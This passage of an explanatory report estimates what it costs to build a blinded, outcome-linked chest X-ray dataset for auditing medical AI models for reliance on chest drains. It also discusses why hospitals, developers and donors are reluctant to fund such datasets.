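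For 135 of the products, the reviewers found only one validation study. In the tuberculosis detection studies, they found that 67% of the datasets were at risk of having too few patients to compare men and women reliably. Sex is one of the easiest attributes to record and divides most patient groups into two large parts. A comparison between individual scanners would usually have far fewer patients in each group.

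## What does it cost to assemble such a dataset?

No one seems to have published the full cost of a dataset with blinded annotations, outcomes and acquisition metadata. An estimate has to combine official fee lists, the hours that a few teams recorded, and assumptions where neither exists. The work consists of approvals and contracts, extraction, de-identification, linkage, annotation, and hosting and upkeep.

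### Getting the images out of the hospital

Curators first need the hospital's permission. Kitamura, Prevedello and Colak (2024), in *Lessons Learned in Building Expertly Annotated Multi-Institution Datasets*, describe the datasets that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) builds for its AI competitions. Local approval may take several months, although hospitals often move faster if they share signed agreements with one another. Agreements that other hospitals had already signed also helped Nightingale's founders reassure hospital lawyers, many of whom interpreted privacy law more strictly than it required.

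The heart study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer took over eight years. Only the hospital's own employees could use its records, so every analyst had to join its staff and the grant money had to go through the hospital. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call these restrictions a major reason for the delay, but admit in a footnote that they themselves deserve more of the blame. None of these accounts gives the cost of lawyers' and managers' time, and no published figure for it seems to exist.

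Extraction is better documented. In a project reported in 2021, a radiologist, a data scientist and a software engineer tried to retrieve 23,186 abdominal CT examinations from three affiliated hospitals in Boston. They obtained 22,852 valid ones in three months, with at least 300 person-hours, or about 47 seconds per examination. They had to reformat patient or examination numbers for 10,089 examinations because the hospitals' systems stored the numbers differently. Their first retrieval method ran only at night, to avoid slowing down clinical work, and would have taken more than a year. A faster method took two weeks, but the team ran out of storage partway, which added another three weeks.

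Most of the hours went on problems that the team had to solve only once, so the 47 seconds is a poor guide to how long a larger or smaller dataset would take. Half as many scans might have taken nearly as long. Barts Health, a London hospital trust, charges £500 a day to build custom datasets, plus computing and storage. At that rate, 300 hours (37.5 eight-hour days) would cost £18,750.

Some hospitals also have to pay to retrieve their own images. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that contracts with storage vendors often impose high per-image fees, and hospitals they worked with on Nightingale had not realised they faced these fees until extraction began. They don't publish the amounts. Even a hypothetical fee of $1 per image would add $32,300 to the cost of 32,300 X-rays.

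De-identification has no published price either. Kitamura and colleagues warn that no automatic tool is reliable enough on its own. RSNA's curators keep only the header fields on an approved list, print every distinct value in those fields once, and check them for names. People also have to check the images, or at least a sample, for names in the pixels.

### Linkage and hosting

From April 2026, NHS England's *Data Access Request Service (DARS) charges* lists £1,431 for a new application, £586 for submitting a list of patients, £2,862 for each dataset linked to that list, £445 per dataset per period, and £1,290 for each delivery. A single linkage to the death register would therefore cost £6,614 before tax. Researchers get England's cancer registrations through the same service, according to NHS Digital's *Cancer Registration Data*.

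NHS England also gives three worked examples, which total £9,641, £38,899 and £205,485. The most expensive includes quarterly updates for three years, and £137,376 of its total is linkage fees, because the fee applies again at every delivery. It also uses a charge of £586 per dataset per quarter instead of the listed £445, which would bring the total down to £193,641. None of the listed charges depends on the number of patients, so a single linkage costs no more for a large audit set than for a small one.

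In the United States, a routine search of the National Death Index costs $350 plus $0.15 per person for each year searched. CDC, the public-health agency that runs the index, lists a rate of $0.21 for another type of search. To find deaths within 12 months of an X-ray, curators usually have to search two calendar years. For 32,300 patients, that costs $10,040 at the lower rate and $13,916 at the higher one.

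The available figures for hosting are for much larger collections. Stotles' *Extension of agreement for the management of an informatics platform*, a public contract listing, values a two-year extension for UK Biobank's research platform at £6.2 million. That platform serves a study of half a million people, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of hosting a small archive. At roughly 10 megabytes each, 32,300 X-rays would take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The lasting expense is more likely to be the staff who answer access requests, correct errors and renew the links to registries. There seems to be no published figure for the cost of maintaining an annotated imaging dataset of this size.

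### A budget for 323 drain-free pneumothoraces

The earlier calculation called for 323 drain-free pneumothoraces, or 32,300 X-rays if one in 100 shows such a case. Suppose that each X-ray comes from a different patient, and that radiologists read all of them without seeing the reports, record the size and position of any pneumothorax, and mark any drain. The cost of their time is

images × readers × minutes per image ÷ 60 × hourly pay

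In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) timed 111 radiologists who each checked 50 chest X-rays for 14 signs. The median time for all 50 was 3,279 seconds, or about 66 seconds per image. Times for mammograms are similar. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. One minute is therefore a reasonable low assumption. The high assumption of three minutes is a guess that allows for careful tracing and notes on doubtful cases.

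Software can speed up the work. The radiologists in the competition took only 39 seconds per image on a second set of 50, for which a model suggested the findings. *Generative AI and foundation models in medical image* describes a team that outlined the abdominal organs in 8,448 CT scans in three weeks by correcting outlines that software had drawn. But a reader who starts from a model's suggestions is no longer independent of the model, which would undermine the audit.

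Kitamura and colleagues use at least three readers for test images. Assuming two would lower the estimate, but two readers who disagree can't settle the matter by a vote. US radiologists earned an average of $170.17 an hour in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologist pay, by workplace* lists averages of $121 in employment services and $218 in outpatient care centres. These are wages, so an employer's full cost would be higher.

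| Assumption | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per image, for each reader | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Readers per image | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Pay per hour | $121 | $218 | 1.8 |
| Total reading hours | 1,077 | 4,845 | 4.5 |
| Total reading cost | $130,000 | $1,056,000 | 8.1 |

Reading time matters most of the three. Before committing, curators can measure it cheaply by timing a few radiologists as they annotate a hundred images.

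The figure of 32,300 images is also an assumption, and it could affect the cost even more. At a hospital that drains nearly every pneumothorax, only one X-ray in 500 might show a pneumothorax without a drain. The curators would then need 161,500 X-rays, and reading them would cost five times as much.

The estimates for the remaining items assume that extraction takes 300 to 600 hours at $100 an hour, and that a technologist spends 5 to 20 seconds checking each image for names. Radiologic technologists earned a median of $80,110 a year in May 2025, or about $39 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Including the search for deaths, the total is $172,000 to $1,137,000, or about $530 to $3,500 for each drain-free pneumothorax. This excludes approvals, vendors' export fees and hosting, for which there are no usable prices.

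Dividing the reading could save money. People without medical training have marked drains well, so technologists could do that part. If marking drains takes a third of the reading time, the low estimate of the reading cost falls from $130,000 to about $101,000. The person who decides whether there is a pneumothorax would also no longer be the one looking for drains.

### What does searching the reports first save?

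Radiologists would spend most of their paid hours on the about 30,000 X-rays, out of 32,300, that show neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The project could save money by searching the written reports first and having the radiologists read mainly the X-rays whose reports suggest either one.

A plain search for "pneumothorax" mostly finds reports that say there isn't one, so the software has to recognise negation. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, it cost $21.80 to have the language model GPT-5.3 Chat detect negation in 1,200 radiology reports, after 6 to 12 hours of work on its instructions. People doing the same task needed about three hours per 100 reports at first, and perhaps half that with practice.

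Suppose the search flags 8% of the X-rays, including every one with a drain but only 90% of the drain-free pneumothoraces. The curators then have to search about 35,900 reports to end up with 323 drain-free cases. A language model would do this for around $650. People working at the speeds in that study would need 540 to 1,080 hours, which could be as long as the low estimate for reading the images, but they would probably work faster if they only had to sort the reports yes or no.

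The search flags about 2,870 X-rays. The radiologists read these and a random 1,500 of the rest, to include healthy patients and to check the search. The table uses the same per-image assumptions as before and prices work on the model's instructions at $100 an hour.

| Item | Read everything: low | Read everything: high | Search first: low | Search first: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading | $130,000 | $1,056,000 | $18,000 | $143,000 |
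| Extraction | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Check for names | $2,000 | $7,000 | Under $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Search for deaths | $10,000 | $14,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Search of reports | None | None | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $172,000 | $1,137,000 | $51,000 | $208,000 |

Searching first cuts the total by 70–80%, but it also biases the audit. The 36 drain-free pneumothoraces that the search misses are mostly ones that the original radiologist overlooked or didn't think worth mentioning, so they will tend to be small and faint. If a model detects 75% of the 323 drain-free cases in the dataset but only 25% of the missing 36, its true sensitivity for drain-free pneumothorax is 70%, but the audit would measure 75%. If the model also detects 80% of the drained cases, the audit would show a gap of five points between the two groups instead of ten. Because the search misses no drained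 cases, this error makes the model's reliance on drains look smaller than it is.

Weighting the random sample corrects this on average, but very imprecisely. The 36 missing cases lie among about 33,000 unflagged X-rays, so a sample of 1,500 would contain only one or two of them. To collect 30, the radiologists would have to read about 27,500 of the unflagged images, which would use up most of the saving. Selecting images with a pneumothorax detector instead of the reports could be worse, because a detector that relies on drains would miss the cases the audit needs.

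Searching reports is therefore a cost-effective way to find a gross failure, such as a model that misses most cases without a drain. An auditor measuring a moderate drop in performance has to pay for at least some broad, blinded reading of the images.

### Is it cheaper to extend an existing archive?

A team that adds annotations to an existing collection such as MIMIC-CXR avoids the cost of extraction and most of the approvals. If it searches the reports, it would pay mainly for reading, at $18,000 to $143,000. Starting from scratch adds $33,000 to $65,000, based on the figures in the table, plus several months for approvals and perhaps three months for extraction. Using an existing collection therefore saves about two-thirds of the money at the low end and under a third at the high end, where reading accounts for most of the cost.

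Access to an existing archive usually costs far less than the archive cost to build. UK Biobank charges £9,000 for three years' access to its most expensive tier, which includes imaging, and for a limited period it is offering the images at the £6,000 rate. It puts its own investment at hundreds of millions of pounds. Computing is extra, but UK Biobank reports that around 90% of projects spend less than £1,000 on it. The archive is no use for a pneumothorax audit, however, because few of its volunteers would have a chest drain when scanned.

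Outcomes are much harder to add later than annotations, because looking up a patient in a cancer registry requires knowing who she is, while marking a drain requires only the images. If the holder has destroyed the key to the study codes, the link can't be restored at any price. Nightingale's staff merge hospital records, registry data and Social Security death records inside the hospital's own systems just before de-identification, according to Tech Brew's *A 40-terabyte dataset could make AI more useful to doctors*.

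Acquisition metadata can also be lost permanently, because hospitals don't always keep the original data. Nightingale's founders learned of a leading academic hospital that began overwriting patients' heart and oxygen monitoring data 24 hours after they went home, to save storage space. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, a guide for clinical researchers, advises collecting acquisition metadata and patient links together with the image files.

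The money is better spent on an existing archive if it already has outcomes and header fields and lacks only annotations. If the archive lacks outcomes and its holder can't identify the patients, a new collection is the better choice. Curators of a new collection can also set test patients aside before any developer has trained on their data, which isn't possible with a public archive.

### Why does nobody want to pay?

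Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe open health data as a public good, which benefits many people whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a $172,000 audit set would save each of 20 hospitals $20,000 by keeping it from buying a faulty model. Together the hospitals would save $400,000, more than twice the cost of the set. But a hospital that paid for the set alone would lose $152,000, so each is better off waiting for another to pay.

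The hospital that supplies the images also takes on a risk that the other participants don't. If someone identifies a patient from the dataset, that hospital faces the complaints and possibly a fine. Its lawyers are held responsible for such losses, but they get no credit when outsiders find faults in another organization's product.

Developers have a reason to pay for test data because regulators ask for it. They have little reason to pay for a thorough audit, which may reveal a fault in their own product, and even less to publish the data, since competitors could train models on the images. Mullainathan and Obermeyer similarly note that technology companies invest heavily in medical data to keep it to themselves.

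Charitable donors have filled part of the gap. Nightingale started with a reported $6 million, and its main backers included Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. That averages $1.2 million for each of the five datasets available at launch, though the money also had to pay for the platform. Donors can insist on open access, and researchers use Nightingale's data free of charge. But the terms forbid commercial use, so a company's staff may use the data for research they intend to publish but not to make a product. Donors may also prefer funding a new dataset to paying for the upkeep of an old one.

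Public programmes often pay for collecting or using data but not for the annotation in between. The UK's Medical Research Council has set aside £1 million to cover researchers' access costs for up to two years (Our Future Health, *New £1 million fund launched to help researchers analyse our data*, 2026). The fund helps scientists use a large existing health study, but an auditor who needs drains marked on images would still have to find money to pay radiologists. Japan's National Institute of Informatics has gathered more than 400 million medical images since 2017, and annotating collections on that scale efficiently is the next major challenge, according to the review that described the organ outlines.

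User fees are the steadiest source of income for upkeep. They have covered all the running costs of the US National Death Index since it opened, with no government appropriation. But whoever runs the audit has to pay them, including academics with no product to sell. Sometimes the fee only moves money from one public body to another. UKRI (2023), the UK's public research funder, agreed in a purchase order to pay NHS Digital £32,435 in data access charges for about three years.

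Licensing moves some of the cost to companies that expect to profit from the data. OPTIMAM's managers are looking for commercial as well as academic and non-profit licensees, according to Cancer Research Horizons' *OPTIMAM mammography image database (OMI-DB)*, which lists no price. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's company, Dandelion Health, also charges product developers for access. They argue that most other commercial efforts with hospital data are unlikely to speed up AI product development on a large scale, because those efforts either don't focus on AI or restrict who can use the data. Licensing suits training data better than audit data, because developers pay to train on the images, which makes them unsuitable for testing, and a holder that depends on developers' fees has a reason not to publish results that embarrass its customers.

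RSNA has avoided most of the cost of annotation by recruiting volunteers. Radiologists who annotate a minimum number of cases become group authors of the article describing the dataset. The organisers limit each person's share to about ten hours and plan for two to three months of annotation. Under the low assumptions, reading all 32,300 X-rays would take about 108 volunteers, while reading only the pre-selected ones and the random sample would take 15. But volunteers earn authorship only once per dataset, so it is unlikely to bring the same people back three years later to mark a newly suspected shortcut.
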